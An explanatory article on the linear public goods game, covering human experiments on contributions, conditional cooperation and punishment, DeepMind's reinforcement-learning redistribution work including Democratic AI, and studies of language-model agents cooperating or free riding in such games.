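# The public goods game in AI research

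## How the linear public goods game works and how people play it

The linear public goods game is an economic experiment about paying for things that benefit everyone. Each player receives tokens worth real money and privately decides how many to put into a shared pot and how many to keep. The experimenter multiplies the total contributions and divides the result equally among all the players, including any who put in nothing. Economists, who also call the game the voluntary contribution mechanism, use it to study goods such as clean air or national defence, which people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for them. AI researchers have used it to train a system that designs rules for sharing the pot, to test whether AI agents cooperate, and to reason about whether rival AI developers will pay for safety work that benefits all of them.

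### The payoff and the dilemma

Suppose there are $n$ players, and player $i$ starts with $e_i$ tokens and contributes $g_i$ of them. That player then earns

$$\pi_i = e_i - g_i + m\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

The number $m$ is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each player gets back from one token put into the pot. It equals the multiplier divided by the number of players, so if the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it among four players, the MPCR is 0.4.

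A player who contributes one more token gives up 1 and gets back $m$, the MPCR, so their own earnings change by $m - 1$. Every player receives $m$, so the group's total earnings change by $nm - 1$. When $m$ is between $1/n$ and 1, the contributor loses but the group gains. The game is then a social dilemma, which is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. If $m$ is above 1, even a selfish player would contribute everything. If $m$ is below $1/n$, each contribution lowers the group's total earnings, so nobody should contribute.

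Take four players with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, which lies between 1/4 and 1. If each player contributes everything or nothing, the possible outcomes are these:

| Players contributing all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

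Each additional contributor raises the group total by 12 tokens. But a contributor who switches to keeping everything also gains 12 tokens, whatever the others do. Their payoff rises from 32 to 44, for example, or from 24 to 36. Economists call it free riding when someone benefits from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing.

Contributing zero is therefore the best choice for a player who cares only about money. In theory, this is still true when the game is repeated for a known number of rounds. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so nobody has a reason to build up goodwill in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

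### What people contribute

In practice, groups usually contribute 40 to 60 percent of their combined endowment, according to *Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of the early experiments. When a group plays repeatedly, contributions typically start near half the endowment and then fall from round to round, usually without reaching zero. Language models given the same game generally do not reproduce this decline. The 40 to 60 percent figure is a rough summary of many different games. Ledyard counted at least twelve choices that go into even a simple version of the experiment, from the sex of the players to whether they can talk, and noted that some experimenter had found a significant effect for each one.

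Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies with 711 groups of players to find out which of these choices affect contributions. Groups contributed more when the MPCR was higher, when players could communicate, when group membership stayed the same throughout, when the instructions presented contributing positively, and when the players were children. They contributed less when endowments were unequal and when the experimenter first asked players to predict what others would do. Experienced players also contributed less, which fits the decline over rounds but does not explain it.

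Economists had long expected larger groups to free ride more, but in a larger group each person may also get a smaller share of the benefit, which lowers the MPCR. With a multiplier of 1.6, for example, the MPCR is 0.4 for four players and only 0.16 for ten. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) varied group size and MPCR separately, using groups of four and ten and MPCRs of 0.30 and 0.75. Larger groups free rode more only when they also had a lower MPCR. At the same MPCR, groups of ten gave, if anything, slightly more than groups of four.

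In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) extended this work to groups of up to 100, running 87 experiments with 1,908 students. At an MPCR of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share than groups of four and ten, but at 0.75, size made no visible difference. One plausible reason is that each member of a larger group had more to gain if everyone contributed. At an MPCR of 0.30, moving from no contributions to full contributions earned each member of a four-person group an extra 10 cents a round on the experiment's scale, and each member of a 100-person group $14.50.

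Most of these students played for course credit over several weeks, and the software recorded a contribution of zero for anyone who forgot to log in. In the later rounds, that happened to 35 to 45 percent of the players in groups of 100, so absence may explain much of the apparent free riding there. Contributions were even higher in three 40-person sessions, each played for cash in one sitting.

People seem to respond to the MPCR when they play repeatedly or compare several versions of the game, but hardly at all when they make a single decision in one version. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024) tested single decisions in groups of four, without feedback. Doubling the MPCR from 0.4 to 0.8 while holding the endowment fixed changed average contributions by less than one percentage point, and contributions stayed at 40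 to 50 percent. The comparison included more than 700 people and could have detected a difference of about eight points.

### Conditional cooperation

The most influential explanation of why people contribute and why they stop comes from *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), which used the same game as the example above, with four players, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. The experiment was designed to measure how a person's contribution depends on what others give, without the person having to guess that amount. Each of the 44 students made two decisions. One was an ordinary contribution. For the other, the student filled in a 21-row table, stating how much to contribute if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20.

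Both decisions could cost money. In each group, a die roll picked one member whose table would count, while the other three members' ordinary contributions counted. The computer averaged those three contributions, found the average in the chosen member's table, and used the amount listed there as that member's contribution. The students played only once, so nobody could be contributing to build a reputation. A selfish player should have written 0 in every row of the table.

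Thirteen of the 44 participants contributed nothing, whatever the others gave. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others contributed more. Six had hump-shaped tables, in which their contributions rose with the others' up to about 10 tokens and then fell. The remaining three fitted no type. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most tended to give less than the others, and only 12 percent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were higher than what the others gave.

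This mixture is enough to produce the decline, even if nobody's attitude changes. For example, suppose a group has one free rider, who gives nothing, and three conditional cooperators. Each cooperator gives 10 tokens in the first round and afterwards gives the average of what the other three members gave in the round before. In the first round, each cooperator sees two contributions of 10 and one of 0, and so gives 6.7 tokens in the second round, then 4.4, then 3.0. If the cooperators instead give a tenth less than that average, the sequence is 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2.

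Contributions in real groups fall more slowly than this arithmetic implies. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023) reports that contributions dropped by about a third of a token per round in ten-round games with groups of three. Fischbacher and colleagues nevertheless concluded that stable positive contributions were very unlikely among anonymous players, even though conditional cooperators outnumbered free riders.

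### Are the cooperators confused?

The table shows what people choose but not why. A conditional cooperator might be following a norm of reciprocity. They might instead be averse to inequity, meaning that they dislike earning less or more than others and weigh that dislike against their own payoff. Or they might have misunderstood the game and believe that matching others' contributions makes them money.

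Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested the last possibility by having people play with computers. A computer gains nothing from a contribution, so a player who gives only to help others, or to be fair to them, should contribute nothing. The players still divided into the same types as before, including conditional cooperators. Those who misunderstood the game cooperated more, and passing the standard comprehension questions did not guarantee understanding. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the results (2016), Burton-Chellew said that many conditional cooperators apparently thought generosity would earn them money.

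*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the comparison with a much larger sample and found similar results. 845 people at the University of Lausanne filled in the contribution table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that contributed at random, again with four players, 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. Before the computer version, they had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group with the computer only. They contributed an average of 6.8 tokens with humans and 6.0 with computers. 76 percent were conditional cooperators with humans, and 69 percent were with computers. Only 7 percent cooperated conditionally with people and gave the computers nothing, as a fair-minded player who understood the game would.

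Some of this could be habit instead of confusion. People who have learned to reciprocate in daily life may keep doing so when they see something like a group described on a screen. The Lausanne researchers accept that possibility, but point out that if habit drives contributions to computers, it may equally drive contributions to anonymous strangers in a laboratory. In that case, neither would be evidence of a considered wish for fair outcomes.

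Defenders of the social explanation have replied in two ways. Granulo and colleagues told half of their 93 participants that contributing zero maximizes one's own income whatever the others do, and explained why. Of those who got this explanation, 67 percent were conditional cooperators, compared with 60 percent of those who did not. In the repeated game, the informed players contributed 7.5 tokens on average and the others 9.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. This evidence is limited because a sample of that size could reliably detect only a gap of about 3.4 tokens (before statistical adjustments), and the added explanation did not significantly improve scores on the comprehension questions. If the explanation left people about as confused as before, the confusion hypothesis also predicts similar contributions.

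Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, made participants pass a quiz before they could play. By their measure, only 2.5 to 4 percent then misunderstood the game, and they concluded that people who played with computers contributed mainly because of social norms. Researchers then disagreed about what counts as understanding. Wang's test question asked how much a player should contribute to maximize earnings if the others had contributed 30 units in total. The 2016 study had asked whether the best contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute. The correct answers are "nothing" and "no", respectively. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74 percent of the participants in Wang's second experiment got the 2016 question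 wrong even after passing the quiz. They also cited an experiment in which about 40 percent of 2,042 people failed a question much like Wang's. Evidently, a person can work out the best contribution in a given case and still believe that contributing influences the others within the same round.

The two accounts also explain the decline differently. Conditional cooperators would cut back because others give less than they expected, while confused players would cut back as they learn that giving less earns them more. Ordinary experiments cannot separate these explanations because players usually see both what the others gave and what they themselves earned. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) showed players the two kinds of information separately, and contributions fell most among those who saw their own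 earnings. Burton-Chellew and West also favoured the learning explanation in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, based on the rates of decline in 237 published games.

Since the 1990s, several independent teams have reported evidence that players are confused about the game. Replies to the 2016 study have not overturned its central finding that people treat computers much as they treat humans. Contributions in the basic game follow a reliable pattern, but they are a poor measure of how much players care about each other. An AI agent that contributes less than the human average may simply have understood the instructions better.

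### Paying to punish

In games with costly punishment, a second stage follows the contributions. Players see what each member of the group gave and can pay to reduce another player's earnings. This punishment is harder to attribute to a misread payoff formula, because the punisher's own loss is obvious.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; journal version 2000) found that people punish free riders heavily even when doing so brings them no material benefit. Players received more punishment the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. Punishment raised contributions sharply. In groups whose membership stayed the same, contributions climbed close to the full endowment, while without punishment they collapsed as usual.

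Players who stay in the same group might punish a free rider to get larger contributions from them later. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the same two economists ruled out that motive by reshuffling 240 students so that no two played together more than once. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. More than 80 percent of the students punished someone at least once, and about three quarters of the punishments went from an above-average contributor to a below-average one. In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of the players contributed 15 tokens or more, while in the last round without it, about as many contributed 5 or fewer.

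At these prices, the threat of punishment can remove the incentive to free ride in the running example, but it depends on someone being willing to pay. A lone free rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than the 32 from contributing like everyone else. Four punishment points cancel that gain by removing 12 tokens. If one contributor buys all four, that player's earnings drop from 24 tokens to 20, which is what everyone would have earned had nobody contributed. The other two contributors keep their 24 and benefit from any increase in cooperation that follows. The punishment leaves the group as a whole 16 tokens poorer for that round.

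If the punishment persuades the free rider to contribute in the next round, each of the other three then earns 32 tokens instead of 24. If the group stays together, that gain of 8 tokens more than repays the 4 that the punisher spent. The two who did not pay to punish gain the same 8 tokens at no cost. Contributing to the pot but leaving others to pay for punishment is called second-order free riding. Punishment is itself a public good, and a player who cares only about money has the same reason not to pay for it as not to pay into the pot. In practice, the problem is less severe because an effective threat costs little. Once everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish, and those who would punish earn the same 32 tokens as those who would not.

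*Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* (Xu, Cadsby and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of four with groups of 40 and found that punishment still worked in the larger groups as long as the MPCR stayed the same. Punishment improved efficiency more in the larger groups, even though one might expect second-order free riding to be worse there because each member can more easily leave the punishing to someone else.

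A more serious difficulty is that people sometimes punish those who contribute, not just free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), ran the game with student groups in 16 cities, again with four players, 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. In some cities, such as Boston and Copenhagen, nearly all punishment fell on people who had contributed less than the punisher. In others, such as Athens and Muscat, players also spent a good deal on antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Revenge for earlier punishment is one likely motive. When players could punish, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of offences such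 as tax evasion, but with only 16 cities it is hard to tell which of these differences matters.

In all of these experiments the researchers decided whether a group could punish. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), let the players decide. At the start of each of 30 rounds, participants chose between a group in which members could punish or reward one another and a group in which they could not. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. Contributions there rose while those in the other group fell toward zero, and people began to switch. By the end more than nine in ten had joined the group with sanctions, where they contributed almost everything, and many of the newcomers had started to punish free riders at their own expense. The participants were German students, and the German city in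 the 2008 comparison, Bonn, was one of those where contributors were rarely punished. It is much less clear whether people would switch in the same way in a place where they could be punished for contributing.

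## Reinforcement learning against free riding: inequity-averse agents and Democratic AI

Free riding pays when players care only about their own earnings and everyone gets an equal share of the pot whatever they put in. AI researchers have tried to change each of these conditions. In 2018 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave artificial players a dislike of unequal earnings. In 2022 another DeepMind team instead trained a neural network to divide the pot. Both teams used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

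### Changing what the players want

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) dates from before language models could play such games. It used a simple video game called Cleanup, in which five agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply, which earns nothing. An agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents failed to cooperate.

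The researchers then subtracted two penalties from each agent's reward, following a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

$$U_i = \pi_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(\pi_j - \pi_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(\pi_i - \pi_j, 0)$$

The first penalty, roughly envy, grows as others get ahead of player $i$, and the second, roughly guilt, grows as player $i$ gets ahead of them. In the earlier four-player example, a lone free rider earns 44 tokens and the others 24, so the guilt penalty is $20\beta$. If $\beta$ is above 0.6, the free rider would rather contribute and earn 32 like everyone else. Agents in Cleanup collect apples at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that gave older rewards gradually less weight.

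Guilty agents solved Cleanup, because clearing waste was the quickest way to let the others catch up. Envy did not help there, since fining a free rider does not make cleaning any more rewarding. Envy worked better in a second game, Harvest, where agents had to avoid overpicking. A single envious agent could deter the other four from overpicking by fining them, although the fines wasted much of what the group gained. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it, which makes it a weak remedy for anyone who does not control all the players.

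### Changing how the pot is shared

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) looked for a better redistribution mechanism, a rule for dividing the multiplied pot among the players. Their game has four players and a multiplier of 1.6, so equal sharing gives the familiar MPCR of 0.4. In every round, one player receives 10 coins. The other three all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

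The researchers started from three standard rules, each with a counterpart in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule splits the pot equally, as in the ordinary public goods game. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what that player contributed. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the pot according to the fraction of their endowment that each player contributed, on the principle that people are responsible for their choices but not for their starting wealth.

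Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, and the players contribute 5, 4, 4 and 4. The pot is 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins. The richer player has given half of their endowment and the others have given all of theirs, so the liberal egalitarian mechanism divides the pot in the ratio 0.5 : 1 : 1 : 1.

| Rule | Payout to the richer player | Richer player's total, with the 5 coins kept | Payout and total for each poorer player |
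|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a different weakness. The strict egalitarian rule rewards free riding. The libertarian rule removes the dilemma, since players get back 1.6 coins for every coin they contribute, but it preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the poorer players a strong reason to contribute but gives the richer player a reason not to. In this example, the richer player would have earned 10 coins by contributing nothing, compared with 8.9 for contributing half and 8.8 for contributing everything.

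People responded to these incentives largely as expected. In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat, which left less to share. A popular rule would have to reward the poorer players without discouraging contributions from the richer player, who had the most to give.

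### Training a rule to win votes

Training a network on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers simulated them. About 4,000 pilot participants first played the game under various rules and endowments. The researchers then trained neural networks to imitate these people by predicting a player's next contribution from what everyone had contributed and received so far.

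The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule had paid them relative to their endowment. The researchers therefore used a formula that made a simulated player more likely to vote for the rule with the higher relative payout.

A separate network learned the redistribution rule. In each round it received the four players' endowments and contributions and output each player's share of the pot. Each of the 10,000 training steps simulated 512 pairs of ten-round games, with one game in each pair under the network's current rule and the other under a fixed rival, the liberal egalitarian rule. This rival had won a simulated tournament against other blends of the three standard rules. After simulating the games, the software calculated the expected votes and adjusted the network to increase the votes for its rule.

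The researchers then tested the trained rule on new people, added the new games to their data and repeated the process. In the final tests, each group played ten practice rounds with equal sharing, then ten rounds under each of two "referees", A and B. One was the AI-designed rule and the other was a rival, and players had to learn from experience how each one worked. They then voted for a referee and played four more rounds for money under one of the two. A referee with three of the four votes had a 75 percent chance of being selected, so players had no reason to misreport their preference.

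The network had no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule simple enough to plot and describe. The rule pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, as liberal egalitarian does, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

Withholding the payout works like punishment, but avoids some of the problems of players punishing each other. Nobody has to pay to impose it, so there is no second-order free riding. The withheld coins go to other players, whereas ordinary punishment destroys money. And because the payout depends only on endowments and contributions in the current round, players cannot use it to take revenge on people who contribute.

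### How people voted

The AI-designed rule won more votes than each of the three standard rules. It also beat a "rational" rule, which the researchers trained in the same way but with simulated players who adjusted their contributions to earn more instead of imitating people. The overall figures below come from the journal article, and the breakdown comes from the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022).

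| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the rational rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 48.0% |
| All | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% |

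The AI-designed rule's win over liberal egalitarian is less impressive than its overall vote share suggests, because most of the lead comes from groups with equal endowments. In the four unequal conditions combined, the rule won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9 percent, which is practically a tie. The overall share is also reported inconsistently. Both versions of the paper give 951 of 1,744 votes, or 54.5 percent, but the preprint's separate counts add up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8 percent.

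In the two most unequal conditions, the AI-designed rule won 47.4 percent of votes, which the article describes as no reliable difference. The published test was one-tailed, so it could show only whether the AI-designed rule was ahead, not whether it was behind. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the rule won 43.5 percent, and the researchers' simulations had indicated that liberal egalitarian was the best rule available in that condition.

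When everyone starts with 10 coins, liberal egalitarian and libertarian are the same rule, because both pay each player 1.6 times their contribution. The AI-designed rule therefore beat liberal egalitarian most clearly when there was no initial inequality to correct. This suggests that training mainly added the harsh treatment of low contributors, since liberal egalitarian already redistributed toward poorer players.

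The rational rule failed when endowments were unequal. It paid mostly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and even the poorer players suffered. Both AI-designed rules were trained on the same voting formula, so the difference came from how the simulated players contributed. With equal endowments the two rules performed almost identically, which suggests that imitating real people mattered mainly when some players started out richer.

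Koster and colleagues also compared their rule with human referees. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour, paid them £2 for each vote they won, and had them divide the pot in groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The AI-designed rule won 62.4 percent of the votes (the preprint gave 63.3 percent). The human referees responded less to contributions, and in particular gave too little to poorer players who had contributed generously.

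The researchers consider this a strong test because people have a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. But the referees were improvising after only a few practice games, while the AI-designed rule had been tuned over millions of simulated ones. The liberal egalitarian rule, also devised by people, almost tied with the AI-designed rule at the same endowments.

### Do votes amount to value alignment?

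Koster and colleagues present Democratic AI as an approach to value alignment, the problem of building AI systems that behave as people want. Its appeal is that researchers do not have to decide what counts as a good outcome. By contrast, the designers of an earlier system, the AI Economist, told it to maximize productivity multiplied by equality, according to the review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025). In a University of Exeter statement (2022), Democratic AI co-author Oliver Hauser said the method ensures that "the AI produces human-compatible solutions".

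That is a strong claim to base on these votes, which mostly reflected voters' self-interest and only partly what they thought was right. In the debriefing survey, the best predictor of a person's vote, by far, was which referee they thought would leave them personally better off. Answers about fairness and the good of the group also predicted votes, but less strongly.

The researchers' choice of voting formula also shaped the result. The formula divides payouts by endowments, so an extra coin for a player who starts with 2 coins counts five times as much toward a vote as an extra coin for a player who starts with 10. This pushes the trained rule toward favouring poorer players. The choice had empirical support, since relative payout predicted real votes against all four rival rules.

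The poorer players also outnumbered the richer one by three to one. Koster and colleagues say they chose the endowments to resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They accept that Democratic AI, as a general method, could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect them now, but did not test this.

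In this game, the minority had some protection. The network trained to maximize total votes, so the richer player's vote counted as much as anyone else's, whereas three satisfied players would have been enough to win a winner-takes-all election. The richer player also held 10 of the group's 16 coins in the most unequal condition and could hurt everyone by withholding them, as happened under the rational rule. A minority that is poor, or whose cooperation the majority does not need, could not exert this pressure.

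The participants came from two online crowdsourcing platforms and lived in the UK or the US, and the researchers recorded no personal information about them. The comparison of 16 cities showed that reactions to punishment vary widely between them, so a rule that cuts off low contributors might be less popular elsewhere. Koster and colleagues also leave open whether people would have voted differently if they had heard the rules explained or known that one referee was an AI.

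*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, a comment by Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), objects to the name "Democratic AI". It describes Democratic AI as "experimental economics coupled with machine learning" and argues that democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy, since it also needs political leadership, organized groups and public debate. Debate matters most here because people may change their minds when they hear each other's arguments, whereas a system that adds up existing preferences treats them as fixed. The comment calls the research potentially important and of high quality. Its objection does not affect the voting results, but it weakens the idea that winning such votes gives a rule democratic legitimacy.

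Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that when an alignment method consults the people it affects, whether it is democratic depends on the procedure that turns their input into rules. Voting can be democratic if done properly, but players in these experiments could only choose between two finished rules, not propose or amend one.

Koster and colleagues regard some of this control by researchers as a safeguard. They say they are not proposing "AI government". They see the method as a way to suggest policies, while people choose the alternatives, examine the results and decide whether to use any of them. That answers the worry about handing power to a machine, but it also means that any policy's legitimacy would have to come from those later decisions and not from the votes in the game.

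### From votes to total earnings

In a follow-up, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) dropped the votes and trained a network to maximize the players' total earnings. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* uses a game in which the pot starts with 200 units and carries over from round to round. In each round, the rule distributes some of the pot among four players, who decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, but the pot is capped at 200 units, and the game ends if the pot runs out.

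Neither simple rule reliably sustained the pot and kept all four players in the game. When everyone received the same amount, players kept too much and the pot usually collapsed. Only 5 percent of these games reached the fortieth and last round with all four players still receiving something. When players received amounts proportional to what they had just returned, 60 percent of games reached the last round, but never with all four still included. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing afterwards, and so had nothing to return.

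The trained network produced total earnings about 150 percent higher than the proportional rule did, with less inequality. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 as one person takes everything, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for the proportional rule. The network shared more equally when the pot was full. It cut off players who returned too little, typically for one to five rounds, and then readmitted them with a generous offer. Still, only 65 percent of its games lasted to the end, and just over half of those still had all four players.

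The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. It blends equal and proportional sharing, and the weight on equal sharing is $(R/200)^{22}$, where $R$ is the size of the pot. At 180 units, that weight is about 0.1, so the rule divides the pot almost entirely in proportion to contributions until the pot is nearly full. In a new experiment, players earned as much in total under the simple rule as under the network, with less inequality. Players later earned more under a retrained network than under the simple rule, but again less equally.

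The network earned players the most. But players under the simple rule rated it as fairer and easier to understand than players under the network rated the network, and were more willing to play under it again. Some of this preference may have come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but said only that the network aimed to make all players as much money as possible.

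In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) extended the idea to large networks, where each player belongs to several overlapping pools. All the players were simulated, and strategies that earned more locally became more common. Equal sharing drove cooperation to almost zero. Proportional sharing kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few players have very many connections, a trained neural network raised cooperation to nearly 100 percent and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3.

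Oin and colleagues also reduced their network to a simpler rule based on how well connected a player is. It protects players with few connections from running out of resources, rewards those in the middle according to what they contribute, and spreads resources away from the best-connected players. It is unknown whether people would cooperate under this rule, because the simulated players in the 2026 study followed a fixed formula for changing strategy, and nobody has yet checked the formula's predictions against human play. By contrast, the simulated players in the 2025 experiments imitated people and predicted quite accurately how new participants would behave.

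## Language models as players: what they contribute and what that predicts

The artificial players described so far each had to be trained for one game. A large language model can play almost any game described to it in text, and researchers call a model used this way a language-model agent. Since 2024 they have put many such agents into social dilemmas, and the results seem to contradict each other.

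### The donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an early and often-cited experiment, used the donor game rather than a public goods game. In the donor game, players meet in changing pairs, and one may give up resources so that the other receives more. A donor who learns that the recipient is a free rider can refuse that player alone, whereas a contributor who holds back tokens from a shared pot hurts the cooperators as much as the free rider.

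Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. Each recipient got twice what the donor gave up, and the donor could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round. The six richest agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

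Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and barely rose with Gemini 1.5 Flash. But cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. In those two runs, the first generation gave away 44 and 47 percent of its resources, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the other three, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending resources to destroy twice as much of theirs. Gemini agents punished in 14.3 percent of encounters and ended up poorer than without this option. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.7 percent. Claude agents punished in only 0.06 percent, yet ended up richer than without the option. Perhaps the threat of punishment was enough to cause this gain, but with five runs it could also be chance.

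It is also unclear whether selection caused Claude's gains. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude tends to make any strategy more generous when revising it, giving would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind, in which agents were removed at random and replaced with agents whose instructions Claude had rewritten. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent, although with ten runs the change was not statistically significant. The agents were doing arithmetic, so the question about generosity remains open.

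### Do reasoning models free ride more?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game. Four players each had 100 points and made a single choice to contribute all of them or none. The experimenters doubled the pot, so the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) was 0.5. The instructions gave the model no goal and described "preferable strategies" as uncertain.

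The experiment compared standard models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model contributed.

| Developer | Standard model | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 23 | DeepSeek-R1: 0 |
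| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking: 93 |

Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in every pair, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed almost every time when it reasoned, and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, mostly kept its points.

These pairs may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within a single model. When they had GPT-4o work through 15 steps before choosing, it contributed in 33 percent of trials instead of 96 percent. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. In one example, the last step GPT-4o generated was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the instructions hadn't mentioned self-interest. When the instructions don't state a goal, the model has to supply one, and reasoning seems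 to make it more likely to choose its own earnings.

Li and Shirado then had groups of GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, much as human conditional cooperators do. When it played with GPT-4o, o1 also became somewhat more cooperative, but not enough to make up for the drop in GPT-4o's contributions. In groups with two of each, the contribution rate fell from 57.5 percent to below 50.

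*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment, in which players choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents, again given no stated goal, played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In the group with sanctions, each agent got 20 more tokens per round to reward or punish the others. Each token spent either gave another agent 1 token or took away 3.

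The standard models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B) on average, compared with 18.3 for the people in Gürerk's experiment. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. The clearest free rider was o1-mini, which gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions. At its medium reasoning setting, o3-mini never gave that little and mostly contributed a steady amount, around half its tokens. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting come from a single run each, so the evidence that reasoning models in general free ride is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

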